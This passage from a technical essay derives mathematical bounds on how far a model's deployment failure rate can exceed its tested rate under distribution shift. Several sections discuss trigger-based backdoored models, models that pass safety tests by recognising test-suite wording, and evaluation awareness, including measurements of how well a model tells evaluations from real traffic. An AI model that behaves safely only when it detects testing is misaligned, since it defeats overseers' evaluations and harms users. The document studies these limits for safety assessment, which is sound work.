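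The lower pivot is zero whenever H includes a model that refuses everything, so it is informative only if H is restricted to models that do useful work. With that restriction, the lower pivot helps separate two problems that D'Amour and colleagues distinguish. They cite a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks reflect the doctors' judgement, so the best predictors on those images must use them, and they will do worse on patients whose lesions no doctor has marked yet. Here even the lower pivot is high, and choosing a different one of the best predictors would not help. In an underspecified problem, the lower pivot is low and the upper pivot is high. Some of the predictors with excellent test results would do well in use, but one cannot tell which from the test results.

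Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly this can defeat an evaluator. He compares a safe model with one that behaves identically except on certain trigger inputs. Let t_P be the share of triggers under P, t_Q their share under Q, and L the difference in the chance of harm between trigger inputs and the rest. For any method of estimating R_Q(h) from m random test prompts, the expected error for at least one of the two models is no less than

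(t_Q · L / 4) · (1 − t_P)^m.

The factor (1 − t_P)^m is the probability that none of the m prompts is a trigger. When none is, the two models produce the same results and no analysis can tell them apart. Suppose triggers make up one in 100,000 test prompts and 20% of deployment inputs, and always lead to harm. A test of 3,000 prompts then contains no triggers 97% of the time, and the formula gives an error of at least 4.9 percentage points. The proof loosens the bound by a factor of two, so the real figure is nearly 10 points, about the same as the error from ignoring the test and guessing 10% for both models.

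For these two models alone, the upper pivot is still zero, since about 300,000 prompts would hit a trigger with 95% probability. It becomes 20% if H also contains models whose triggers are arbitrarily rare under P or absent from it, so the floor depends on H here too. Triggers can be ordinary conditions. In one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car rarely encounters snow in its tests and then goes to an owner who drives in a snowy region.

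Srivastava also considers an evaluator who chooses each prompt based on earlier answers. Here he scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, and the guaranteed error is only about 0.0002 percentage points with the same t_P and m. It is so small because a random set of triggers has, on average, the same probability under every distribution, so it is as rare in deployment as in testing. For a large gap, something must make the triggers more common in deployment than in testing, as geography does for the car. This is a fair objection to taking the supremum over every imaginable model. The supremum treats a model with a very improbable defect the same as a plausible one, and the evaluator has to decide which models to leave out when choosing H.

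Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that a small amount of data from Q cannot guarantee an excess risk below the upper pivot either. Their proof uses two inputs whose correct labels in deployment depend on a coin flip that does not affect the data from P. A learner that has no examples of these inputs from Q has to guess their labels. For some P and Q, its excess risk then reaches the upper pivot with a probability of at least one in eight. But the theorem covers only very small samples from Q, with fewer than 13 examples when the upper pivot is 1%.

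### The strong modulus

A modest amount of deployment data can therefore change the picture. Suppose that such data have already shown that the tested model's deployment rate is at most ε1, and that the evaluation has shown that its evaluation rate is at most ε2. The strong modulus is the highest deployment rate compatible with both:

δ(ε1, ε2) = sup { R_Q(h) : h in H, R_Q(h) ≤ ε1, R_P(h) ≤ ε2 }.

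Hanneke and Kpotufe's full definition is slightly different. It keeps only the models that pass the limit on Q, then measures excess P-risk against the best of those. The two versions agree whenever ε1 is above the lower pivot, which is always true if H contains a harmless model.

For example, suppose H consists of five models with known pairs of rates, and the evaluator does not know which of them is under test.

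| Model | R_P | R_Q | R_P at most 0.1%? | R_Q at most 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | yes | yes |
| B | 0% | 0.1% | yes | yes |
| C | 0.05% | 0.4% | yes | yes |
| D | 0% | 30% | yes | no |
| E | 2% | 3% | no | yes |

After 3,000 test prompts without a failure, ε is 0.1%, which rules out only model E. The highest deployment rate among A, B, C and D is 30%, so δ(0.1%) = 30%. The lower pivot is 0%, from model A, and the upper pivot is 30%, from model D. Three million prompts without a failure would also rule out C, but the highest possible deployment rate would still be 30%.

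Suppose that deployment data exclude rates above 5%. This rules out D, and the strong modulus is δ(5%, 0.1%) = 0.4%, the rate of model C. The evaluation alone bounds the deployment rate at 30%, and the deployment data alone bound it at 5% (or 3%, for an evaluator who looks up the worst model in H that is still possible). The combined bound is much lower because the evaluation rules out E, which is consistent with the deployment data, and the deployment data rule out D, which no evaluation can do.

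A sample of 59 deployment outputs, all harmless, excludes harm rates above 5% with 95% confidence. Excluding rates above 0.4% from deployment data alone would take 748 harmless outputs. A Bonferroni correction for relying on two bounds raises the 59 outputs to 72 and ε from 0.1% to 0.12%. The bound on the deployment rate is still 0.4%, since no model in H has an evaluation rate between 0.05% and 2%.

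The limit does not have to be 5% either, since any limit from 0.4% to just below 30% gives the same result. Nine harmless outputs are enough to exclude 30%. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove more generally that, for a fixed ε2, a strong modulus below ε1 stays constant as ε1 decreases, until ε1 equals the modulus. Rough deployment data can therefore be as good as precise data if the dangerous models in H are far worse than the others.

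### When the two moduli differ

The strong modulus is never higher than the smaller of ε1 and δ(ε2). It can be lower if some models do well under P for a reason that does not hold under Q. When it is lower, combining the two kinds of data gives a tighter bound than using either alone.

Hanneke and Kpotufe illustrate this with a spurious feature, which correlates with the right answer in the source data but not in the target data. The task is to estimate y from two features, x1 and x2, where y is x1 plus noise. Under P the two features are always equal, so each predicts y equally well, while under Q they are independent. H contains only predictors of the form c·x1 or c·x2, where c is a number. With squared error as the loss, the excess risks are as follows.

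| Predictor | Excess risk under P | Excess risk under Q |
|---|---|---|
| c·x1 | (1 − c)² | (1 − c)² |
| c·x2 | (1 − c)² | 1 + c² |

With c = 1, both predictors are perfect under P, but the one that uses x2 has an excess risk of 2 under Q, so the upper pivot is 2. (The paper gives it as 1, but its formula yields 2, and any value of at least 1 is enough for the argument.) Every predictor based on x2 has an excess risk of at least 1 under Q, so a little data from Q is enough to exclude them all. Each predictor based on x1 has the same excess risk under P and Q, so a low excess risk under P guarantees a low one under Q.

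A safety evaluation could have the same problem. One model might refuse dangerous requests because they are dangerous, and another because they are worded like the requests in well-known test suites. If all the dangerous requests in the test have this wording and none of the safe ones do, both models get perfect scores. A few dangerous requests written in ordinary users' words would show the difference between the models.

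Hanneke and Kpotufe also give an exact condition for when the moduli do not differ in this way. In the part of H with deployment risk above the upper pivot, deployment risk has to fall as evaluation risk falls. Below the upper pivot, among the models that the deployment data leave possible, those with the best evaluation results must include some whose deployment risk is at or near the highest. Evaluation data then add nothing. The five models violate this requirement because, once D is excluded, the model with the highest deployment risk is E, which also has the worst evaluation result of them all.

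A filter that blocks every message above some danger score is an example with no gap. Suppose the best threshold differs between P and Q. As the evaluator moves the threshold from the best setting for Q to the best setting for P, evaluation errors fall and deployment errors rise all the way. If deployment data rule out every threshold beyond some point on this path, the threshold at that point has both the fewest evaluation errors and the most deployment errors of those left.

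No gap can exist if the loss and the class are both convex, as in ordinary linear regression with squared error. A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The proof starts with a predictor whose risk is low under P but above ε1 under Q, and gradually blends it with one whose risk is low under both. Because the loss is convex, every blend's risk under P stays below the limit. The risk under Q changes continuously, so some blend has a risk of exactly ε1 under Q. That blend passes both checks, so the strong modulus is at least ε1.

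The theorem is about predictors with numerical outputs, but the same steps work for failure rates if H contains random mixtures of its models. A system that sends each request to model D with a probability of one in six, and otherwise to model A, has an evaluation rate of 0% and a deployment rate of 5%. If H includes this system, the strong modulus in the example goes back up from 0.4% to 5%, and the evaluation adds nothing to the deployment data. The same problem can arise with a single language model, which may have a milder form of model D's defect and fail on some of the same inputs only some of the time. To claim the 0.4%, an evaluator needs a reason to believe that the tested model has the defect either in full or not at all.

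## Bounds on the modulus from distances between the two distributions

Calculating δ(ε) from its definition means finding the worst model in H, and outside toy examples nobody can list H. The usual way around this is to measure how far apart P and Q are, and to prove an inequality that holds for every model in H:

R_Q(h) ≤ F(R_P(h), distance between P and Q),

where F never falls as R_P(h) rises. Hanneke and Kpotufe point out that any such inequality also bounds the modulus. A model with an evaluation rate of at most ε has a deployment rate of at most F(ε, distance). This is true of all such models, so it is true of their supremum, and

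δ(ε) ≤ F(ε, distance).

The ceiling may be high because the modulus itself is high, in which case only stronger assumptions or more data will help. If the formula is loose, a better one could give a lower ceiling from the same facts.

### Four bounds for any pattern of failures

We assume covariate shift, meaning that the chance of harm on an input x is the same number r(x) in testing and in use, but we make no assumption about which inputs cause harm.

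The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. The gap between the two failure rates is the sum of (Q(x) − P(x)) · r(x) over all inputs. It is largest if the model always fails where Q(x) exceeds P(x) and never fails elsewhere, and it then equals TV. Hence

δ(ε) ≤ ε + TV.

If instead no input is more than B times likelier under Q than under P, the evaluator can replace Q(x) with B · P(x) in the sum for R_Q(h), which gives

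δ(ε) ≤ Bε.

The chi-square divergence, χ², is the variance of the density ratio Q(x)/P(x) when x comes from P. The gap between the failure rates is the covariance of this ratio with r(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The ratio has a standard deviation of √χ², and r(x), which lies between 0 and 1, has one of at most √(R_P(1 − R_P)). For ε up to one half, therefore,

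δ(ε) ≤ ε + √(χ² · ε(1 − ε)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of ln(Q(x)/P(x)) when x comes from Q, in units called nats. The data processing inequality implies that discarding information can't increase it. If the evaluator discards everything except whether the output was harmful, two coins remain, with probabilities R_Q and R_P, and

R_Q · ln(R_Q/R_P) + (1 − R_Q) · ln((1 − R_Q)/(1 − R_P)) ≤ KL.

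The bound on δ(ε) is the largest R_Q that satisfies this inequality when R_P = ε. It has no simple formula but is quick to compute numerically. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) inverts the same expression to turn a bound on a divergence into an explicit bound on risk.

The table puts numbers into each bound. An ε of 0.1% is what 3,000 clean prompts support.

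| Distance between P and Q | Bound on δ(ε) | At ε = 0.1% | At ε = 0.01% | Limit as ε goes to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV = 0.05 | ε + TV | 5.1% | 5.01% | 5% |
| B = 10 | Bε | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| χ² = 9 | ε + √(χ² · ε(1 − ε)) | 9.6% | 3.0% | 0% |
| KL = 1 nat | highest R_Q allowed by the inequality | 22% | 16% | 0% |

The rows make assumptions of different strengths, so they are not a ranking. For example, a density ratio of at most 10 implies a χ² of at most 9, but a χ² of 9 allows a few inputs with much higher ratios.

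Only the TV bound has a floor, because TV does not distinguish inputs that are somewhat more common in deployment than in testing from inputs that never occur in testing. If 5% of deployment inputs are of a kind missing from the test, and the rest are distributed as in the test, then TV is 0.05. A model that fails on exactly the missing kind reaches the floor, since it has no test failures and the upper pivot is 5%. The other three distances are infinite in this case, so their bounds are vacuous.

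An evaluator can avoid the infinity by counting the missing inputs separately. If a share η of Q lies outside what P covers, and the density ratio is at most B on the rest, then δ(ε) ≤ Bε + η. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) has a bound of this shape, in which a divergence multiplies a power of the test error and an extra term accounts for the region P does not cover. One parameter selects the divergence from a family that includes chi-square, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020). The survey also notes that estimating the extra term requires labelled data from the target.

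The KL bound does approach zero, but extremely slowly. Suppose a set of inputs has probability ε in testing and a larger probability q in use. The set contributes about q · ln(q/ε) to the divergence. Making it a thousand times rarer in testing adds only 6.9 to the logarithm, so a divergence of 1 nat still allows a large q. When ε is one in a million, the bound is 9.5%. It falls to 1% only when ε is about 1 in 10^46.

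This slowness is unavoidable for anyone who knows only the distance, because for any ε in the table, some pair of distributions exactly 1 nat apart has a modulus equal to the bound. The other three formulas are tight in the same sense. Hanneke and Kpotufe mention Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), as a quick way to get from KL to a bound on the modulus, but the resulting bound is looser. With 1 nat it gives 71% where data processing gives 22%, and it does not shrink to zero as ε does.

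Even a tiny divergence between the two distributions does not limit how severe the worst single event can be. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves this by moving a fraction 2/N of a distribution's probability far into its tail. When N is one million, the KL divergence can be below 0.00002 nats while the value exceeded once in a million draws rises from 13.8 to at least 18.8. The average failure rate barely changes here, but forecasts of the worst query among a million, like those of Jones and colleagues, could be badly wrong.

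### Loose formulas and high moduli

The invented example with tool tasks, which make up 0.1% of P and 20% of Q, shows both reasons for a high ceiling. TV is 0.199, the highest density ratio is 200, χ² is about 39.6 and KL is about 0.88 nats. At ε = 0.1%, all four formulas give exactly 20%. If any pattern of failures is possible, 20% is also the true modulus, so no other formula could give a lower ceiling.

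With 30,000 clean prompts instead of 3,000, ε falls to 0.01%, and both the modulus and the density ratio bound fall to 2%. The chi-square bound falls only to 6.3%, the KL bound to 14%, and the TV bound to 19.9%. These three bounds are now loose by the amount they exceed 2%, because each summarizes the two distributions in a single number that no longer fits the worst model.

The four distances also don't depend on what the evaluator knows about the models. If no model in H fails on plain questions or on more than 5% of tool tasks, the modulus at ε = 0.1% is 1%, but TV is still 0.199 and its bound is still 20%.

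Conditional shift can make the bounds false, not just loose. If the same inputs occur equally often in testing and use but cause harm more often in use, every distance between the input distributions is zero. *Available Guardrails* (2026) makes this point about density ratios, which in that case "contain no corrective signal". It tested a system that may decline to answer. After a conditional shift of 5%, fresh labels restored most of the system's precision, but the system then answered only about half as often.

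A distance between outputs avoids this problem. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) compares the actions a model takes in testing with those it takes in deployment. If harm depends only on the action, the gap between the failure rates is at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of actions, which is at most √(2 · JS), where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. When testing and deployment are equally common, JS equals the information an action gives about whether the model is being tested or deployed. Even when JS is only 0.005 nats, the bound allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points. Measuring JS also requires a record of how this particular model acts in deployment, which nobody has before release.

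### Distances that depend on the model class

In their transfer learning course slides, *Lecture 2*, Feng and Tian (2024) say the total variation bound is loose because one step in its proof takes the worst case over every measurable set of inputs. Only the sets on which some model in H could fail matter, and several distances restrict the worst case to those sets.

The most direct is the Y-discrepancy, the largest gap between the two failure rates for any model in H:

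disc_Y = sup |R_P(h) − R_Q(h)| over all h in H,  so  δ(ε) ≤ ε + disc_Y.

disc_Y is defined using failure rates rather than input distributions, so the bound still holds under conditional shift. It is never larger than the total variation (TV) between the joint distributions of inputs and outcomes. In the tool example with failures capped at 5% of tool tasks, disc_Y is 5% of 19.9%, or just under 1%. The bound at ε = 0.1% is then 1.1%, which is close to the true 1% and far below the 20% bound from TV.

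The Y-discrepancy can still be large when δ(ε) is small. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2019), which introduced the transfer exponent, has an example that fits a message filter. Suppose the filter blocks messages above some danger score, and the correct threshold is 0.5. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2 in testing and from 0 to 1 in use. A filter whose threshold is slightly off makes twice as many errors in use as in testing, so δ(0.1%) is 0.2%. But disc_Y is 25%, so the bound is 25.1%. That 25% comes from filters with thresholds at 0, 1 or 2, which do so badly in testing that nobody would release them.

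The obvious fix is to take the largest gap only over models that pass the test, which Hanneke and Kpotufe call localising the discrepancy. In the filter example, this gives exactly 0.2%. But it is nearly circular as a way to certify models, because finding the largest gap among models with an evaluation rate of at most ε requires already knowing roughly their highest deployment rate, which is δ(ε).

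A coarser distance is easier to use. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) concerns the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools and instructions. It divides tasks into a fixed list of categories E_1 to E_m and computes

½ · Σ |Q(E_i) − P(E_i)|,

which is total variation restricted to those categories. The paper gives a condition under which this number limits the change in average reward for every agent in its class. For failure rates, one sufficient condition is that each model in H fails equally often within a category in testing and in use. The number then ignores differences that don't matter, such as new wordings of the same task. If the condition is false, it ignores differences that do.

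Ben-David and colleagues introduced a discrepancy for classifiers that does not require labels. It asks how much more often two classifiers in H can disagree under one distribution than under the other:

disc_A = sup |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)| over all pairs h, h′ in H.

Disagreement between two classifiers is visible on unlabelled inputs. To get from disagreement to errors, the proof compares h with a reference classifier h*. Whenever h errs under Q, either it disagrees with h* or h* errs too, so R_Q(h) is at most Q(h ≠ h*) + R_Q(h*). Changing Q to P in the disagreement term costs at most disc_A. Under P, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them errs, so P(h ≠ h*) is at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*). Adding up,

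δ(ε) ≤ ε + disc_A + λ,  where λ = R_P(h*) + R_Q(h*).

The best choice of h* is the classifier with the lowest combined error, and λ is then called the joint error. (Hanneke and Kpotufe's version has one more term, because it bounds excess risk.)

The joint error λ is easy to forget, but the bound is false without it. Suppose a slang phrase makes up 10% of messages in both the test data and deployment, but is a threat in the test data and a joke among the real users. The inputs have the same distribution, so disc_A is zero. But every filter must either flag the phrase or allow it, so it errs on 10% of messages in one of the two places. The joint error is 10%, and so is the deployment error of a filter with a perfect test record. The bound is high in this case because the modulus is high. In other cases, λ makes the bound loose. If P and Q are identical and the best filter errs on 1% of messages,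 λ is 2%, and the bound is ε + 2% although the modulus is ε. Finding λ also requires labels from deployment, so the full bound can't be computed from unlabeled data, although disc_A can.

### The transfer exponent

All the class-dependent bounds so far add a distance to ε, so they have a floor whenever the distance is positive. The transfer exponent was designed to avoid that. A number ρ is a transfer exponent, with a constant C, if every h in H satisfies

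R_Q(h) ≤ C · R_P(h)^(1/ρ) + upper pivot,  so that  δ(ε) ≤ C · ε^(1/ρ) + upper pivot.

This bound has the same limit as the modulus when ε goes to zero. With ρ = 1 and an upper pivot of zero, the deployment rate is at most C times the evaluation rate. A density ratio of at most B guarantees this with C = B. With ρ = 2, C = 1 and an upper pivot of zero, the bound is √ε, so an evaluation rate of 0.1% gives a bound of about 3.2% on the deployment rate.

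An exponent of 2 can arise if a test has too few borderline cases. Suppose every dangerous message has a score between 0 (borderline) and 1 (blatant), and a filter with threshold t misses those below t. In real use the scores are spread evenly, so the filter misses a share t. In the test suite blatant messages are more common, and only a share t² scores below t. A filter that misses 0.1% of the dangerous messages in testing therefore misses 3.2% of them in use. Hanneke and Kpotufe use distributions of this kind to show that transfer is asymmetric. If the two distributions were swapped, the filter would miss a smaller share in use than in testing. Total variation is the same in both directions, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

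For the same filter, the older formulas give much looser bounds. The density ratio grows without limit near the borderline, so the bounds from B and χ² are vacuous. TV is 0.25 and gives a bound of 25.1%, while KL is about 0.31 nats and gives 8.7%. The true modulus is 3.2%, and the bound from the transfer exponent matches it because the class contains only thresholds.

In a more extreme example from the 2019 paper, the test and deployment inputs lie on two spheres of different sizes, so they never overlap, and every classifier in H uses only the direction of an input, not its length. TV is at its maximum of 1, and KL and the density ratio are infinite or undefined. Yet δ(ε) = ε, because each classifier makes the same errors on both spheres. Similarly, a test written entirely in lower case would be equally informative about users who type in capitals, provided every model in H ignores case.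 Whether real models ignore case has to be tested, because it can't be determined from the distance between the inputs.

The exponent can also describe a test that is harder than real use. If difficult prompts are ten times as common in testing as in use, and every model in H fails only on those prompts, then C is 0.1 and the deployment rate is a tenth of the evaluation rate. A bound of the form ε plus a distance can never fall below ε. The density ratio bound can't either, because some input must be at least as likely in use as in testing.

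However, the exponent's accuracy depends mostly on knowledge of H. Specifying C, ρ and the upper pivot means describing how the worst models in H behave in deployment, so an evaluator who picks ρ = 1 because it makes the formula look good has assumed most of the conclusion.

### Wasserstein distance and smoothness

The Wasserstein distance W_1 takes into account how similar inputs are. It is the average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn P into Q. It helps only if similar inputs have similar chances of harm. Suppose that for every model in H, and every two inputs x and x′,

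|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′),

where d is the distance between inputs and L is a fixed number, called a Lipschitz constant. Moving probability by a distance d then changes the failure rate by at most L · d, and

δ(ε) ≤ ε + L · W_1.

A yes-or-no harm label on text may satisfy this condition only when L is too large for the bound to be useful. Changing one character of a prompt, such as a digit in a dose, can turn a refusal into compliance. If d counts edited characters, a label that can flip after one edit needs L = 1. Any two different prompts are at least one edit apart, so W_1 is at least as large as TV, and with L = 1 the Wasserstein bound is never better than the TV bound. The Wasserstein bound is vacuous for real prompts, which usually differ by dozens of characters.

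If d is measured between embeddings, the lists of numbers models use to represent text, paraphrases are close together, but their chances of harm may still be far apart. In the example from Angell and colleagues, one rewording raised the chance of compliance from almost zero to 19%. If the two wordings are 0.05 apart in the embedding, L is at least 3.8, and a W_1 of 0.27 makes the bound vacuous. Random sampling of responses makes r(x) smoother than a single yes or no would be, but there is no guarantee of how much smoother.

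L is hard to find even when the inputs are numbers. In *TRACE*, Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026) use the Wasserstein bound to judge whether an updated model can safely replace the current one. They call the true constant "computationally intractable" and substitute a high quantile, such as the 99th percentile, of the gradients on held-out examples. Their guarantee therefore holds only if that substitute is at least as large as the true constant. This condition is doubtful for rare failures, because the harm may come from the 1% of inputs with the steepest gradients.

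Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, argue that Wasserstein certificates quickly become intractable or vacuous for large networks. They use the Hellinger distance instead, which compares the square roots of the two probabilities at each point and runs from 0 to 1. Their bound needs only the mean and variance of the loss in testing. It doesn't require the loss to be smooth, so it works with yes-or-no labels. At a Hellinger distance of 0.1 and ε = 0.1%, the bound is 3.0%. At that distance it can't fall below about 2.0%, however small ε is, for the same reason that the total variation bound has a floor.

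A large Wasserstein distance does not imply a high modulus either. If every deployment document carries ten pages of boilerplate that does not affect any model in H, W_1 is large and δ(ε) = ε. Conversely, if every deployment prompt differs from a test prompt by one character, W_1 is a single edit, but δ(ε) is 100% if any pattern of failures is possible.

### Inputs that drift after release

Some recent bounds let Q change over time. Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, assumes that the total variation between the distributions at two times is at most c · t^a, where t is the time between them, c is a speed and a is at most 1. Since total variation cannot exceed 1, neither can the drift term. Applied to a frozen model that an evaluator tested at release, and still under covariate shift, this assumption gives

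δ(ε) ≤ ε + min(1, c · t^a).

With a = 1 and a hypothetical speed of 1% a month, the upper bound for ε = 0.1% is 5.1% after five months and vacuous after a hundred months.

Baranovski's own theorem, which covers choosing between models by their scores on past data, is limited by the same cap. Data from long before deployment contribute the maximum possible loss to the bound. As the record gets longer, nearly all the data are that old, and the bound approaches a value that the risk could never exceed anyway. Real distributions, however, can move back toward earlier ones. In sixteen years of US flight delays, the best predictor changed with the seasons and changed back, and with at least 250 flights a month, weighting all periods equally worked best. A bound that counts only elapsed time is loose for such data, because last winter may resemble next winter more than last summer does. Baranovski's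 general version allows for this by measuring distance along a path that can return to its starting point.

*Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (Landers, 2026) takes the model into account by measuring how fast its score changes as the inputs move. This speed is the product of the model's gradient and the velocity of the inputs. Let G be the average square of this speed, summed over a deployment of length T. If the chance of harm changes at most β times as fast as the score, the variance of the failure rate over time is at most β²TG/π². This limits how much the rate fluctuates but not how high it is. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the same assumptions also imply that the rate at any time up to T is at most the rate at release plus β√(TG). G stays at zero if the inputs drift only in directions that the model ignores, even if they drift a long way.

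The assumption about β can fail even under pure covariate shift, as Landers showed in a simulation. As the inputs moved, the model's score hardly changed, but the odds that each answer was correct did, which changed the model's average loss. The bound based on the gradient alone failed in all 400 runs of this kind. Adding a term for the change in the correct answers made the bound hold, but an evaluator would need to know how those answers vary along the path. The method also needs inputs that move continuously, such as the readings of the 16 gas sensors in the paper's main experiment, so text would have to be embedded first.

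In *ToolChain-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) propose a rule for AI agents that retrieve documents and call tools. The rule stops risky runs and hands them to a person or a safer procedure. They aim to keep the share of runs that are accepted and then fail below a target, which is 8% in most of their experiments. To allow for drift, they add L · W_1 to the target and estimate both factors from summaries of past runs. They say the result is a warning score, not an exact guarantee.

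In their audit on simulated tasks that became harder halfway through, the estimated margin had a median of 67.5 percentage points, while accepted failures made up 0.3% of runs. The gap is this large partly because the rule stopped 97.7% of the runs, so accepted failures could not have exceeded 2.3%, whatever the drift. Counting the stopped runs therefore gave a far lower ceiling than the distance did. Roughly one in eight of the runs that the rule let through failed.

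## Models that can tell a test from real use

Each distance formula reduces the difference between P and Q to a single number. If any pattern of failures is possible, the modulus δ(ε) also has an exact form, which comes from the problem of guessing whether an input is from a test or from real use. The easier it is to guess correctly, the higher the modulus.

### The modulus as a detection problem

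Let x be everything the model receives, including the system prompt and the results of any tool calls. A frozen model then has the same chance of harm r(x) wherever x occurs, as long as the harm label depends only on x and the output. Every difference between testing and use is then a covariate shift. If H contains every possible r,

δ(ε) = max Σ Q(x) · r(x),  over all r between 0 and 1 with Σ P(x) · r(x) ≤ ε.

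Suppose a detector labels an input x "deployment" with probability r(x). Its false-alarm rate is the probability that it gives this label to a test input, Σ P(x) · r(x). Its power is the probability that it gives this label to an input from real use, Σ Q(x) · r(x). These are the two sums in the formula, so δ(ε) is the highest power of any detector with a false-alarm rate of at most ε, and the worst model in H fails exactly when the best such detector gives the label "deployment".

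The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, identifies the best detector. This detector outputs "deployment" if the density ratio Q(x)/P(x) is above a threshold k and "evaluation" if the ratio is below k. If the ratio equals k, it chooses at random, with probabilities that make the false-alarm rate exactly ε.

The proof is short. Write r* for this detector and r for any other with a false-alarm rate of at most ε. Where Q(x) exceeds k · P(x), r* is 1, so r cannot be higher. Where Q(x) is below k · P(x), r* is 0, so r cannot be lower. Hence, for every x,

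(r*(x) − r(x)) · (Q(x) − k · P(x)) ≥ 0.

Summing over all inputs shows that the power of r* exceeds that of r by at least k times the difference in their false-alarm rates. That difference cannot be negative, because the false-alarm rate of r* equals the maximum allowed, ε.

If no single input has much probability, the detector never needs to randomize. δ(ε) is then the largest probability under Q of any set of inputs whose probability under P is at most ε. In the invented example with tool tasks, the density ratio is 200 for tool tasks and about 0.8 for plain questions. At ε = 0.1%, the best detector labels every tool task "deployment", so its power is 20%. At ε = 0.01%, it can label only a tenth of the tool tasks this way, so its power is 2%. Both figures match the modulus for models that may fail on either kind of input.

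The worst model can do its damage without recognising that it is being tested. In the tool example, it handles tools badly, and tools are rare in the test. Evaluation awareness matters because a model that can estimate whether it is in a test could come close to the worst case across many kinds of input at once. But the maximum also covers patterns of failure that no real network could compute, so it may overstate the danger from an actual model.

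### Two bell curves

Suppose that the only relevant difference between test inputs and real ones is a score, such as how informal the writing is. In both places the score follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, but its mean is higher in real use by a fixed shift. The density ratio rises with the score, so the best detector answers "deployment" above some cut-off. A false-alarm rate of ε puts the cut-off at −σ · Φ⁻¹(ε), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The share of real inputs above that cut-off is

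δ(ε) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(ε) + shift/σ ).

The table gives the result for the evaluation rates that about 3,000, 30,000 and three million clean prompts support. It also shows how often the best detector guesses correctly when half the inputs come from tests and half from real use.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Correct guesses | δ(0.1%) | δ(0.01%) | δ(0.0001%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 1.8% | 0.33% | 0.009% |
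| 2 | 84% | 14% | 4.3% | 0.29% |
| 3 | 93% | 46% | 24% | 4.0% |

A detector that is right only 69% of the time still allows a failure rate in deployment 18 times the rate in evaluation. The upper pivot is zero in every row, so more testing always helps, but it helps slowly when the shift is large. At a shift of three standard deviations, three million test prompts without a failure still allow a 4% failure rate in deployment.

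The exact formula gives a much tighter bound here than the distances do. For a shift of one standard deviation and ε = 0.1%, the true modulus is 1.8%. KL is half a nat, which gives a bound of about 13%, and TV is 0.38, which gives a bound of 38%. The density ratio is unbounded, so its bound is vacuous.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter use the same calculation to certify image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their method classifies many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the other answers have a combined probability of ε. If an attacker alters the image by a distance d, the centre of the noise also moves by d, and the combined probability of the other answers can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) + d/σ). The most common answer cannot change while this bound is below one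 half. With ε = 0.1%, the certificate covers every alteration smaller than 3.09σ.

That certificate needs no assumption about the classifier, because whoever runs the classifier adds the noise and so knows both distributions exactly. A safety evaluator can design the test distribution P but cannot choose the deployment distribution Q, and has no formula for how much more likely a given prompt is under Q than under P.

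### How recognisable current evaluations are

Williams and colleagues measured how well a current model can serve as the detector. They collected trajectories (full records of a conversation or task) that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had produced in real ChatGPT traffic and in conventional evaluations. These evaluations included tests for scheming and for cheating on graded tasks, the public benchmarks SWE-Bench (software) and AIME (mathematics), and two private benchmarks. A separate call to GPT-5.2, with nothing else in its context, read each trajectory and classified it as real traffic or an evaluation.

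The detector classified between 98.9% and 100% of the trajectories in each group of evaluations as evaluations, but only 5.38% of the production conversations. In its written reasoning, it mostly cited obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The production conversations it mistook for evaluations came largely from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

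A hypothetical model that causes harm exactly when this detector outputs "production" would fail in at most 1.1% of the evaluation trajectories and in about 95% of the real conversations. If H contains such a model, δ(1.1%) is at least about 95%. This calculation uses only the detector's results, and Williams and colleagues did not find any model that behaves this way.

An evaluator would notice a failure rate of 1.1% within a few hundred prompts, but a lower rate is harder to catch. If the hypothetical model caused harm on a random one in eleven of the same occasions, it would fail in at most 0.1% of evaluations and in 8.6% of real conversations, so δ(0.1%) is at least 8.6%. It could be as high as 79% if the detector's verdicts came from a bell-shaped score, because its two error rates would then correspond to a shift of 3.9 standard deviations between evaluations and real conversations.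 The published rates describe the detector at only one cut-off, so they are not enough to determine which figure is closer to the truth.

The detector may have had an easier job than a model in the middle of a task. It was given whole trajectories, including GPT-5.2's later actions, whereas a model has to choose each action from what has happened so far. Also, the production sample contained only ordinary ChatGPT conversations, without traffic from the coding product Codex or from companies' own software, while several of the evaluations were coding tasks. A detector can therefore score well partly by telling coding from chat, and real coding work may look much more like SWE-Bench than chat does. However, this detector was a model answering a question, and a classifier trained for the purpose might do better.

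The difference mostly disappears if the test prompts come from real traffic. Williams and colleagues ran the same detector on simulated deployments, in which GPT-5.2 wrote new replies to conversations from earlier users. The share of conversations that the detector labeled as evaluations was within a factor of 2.6 of the share in production, so it was at most 14%. The hypothetical model would therefore fail in at least 86% of the simulated conversations, and a tester would usually see a failure within the first two or three.

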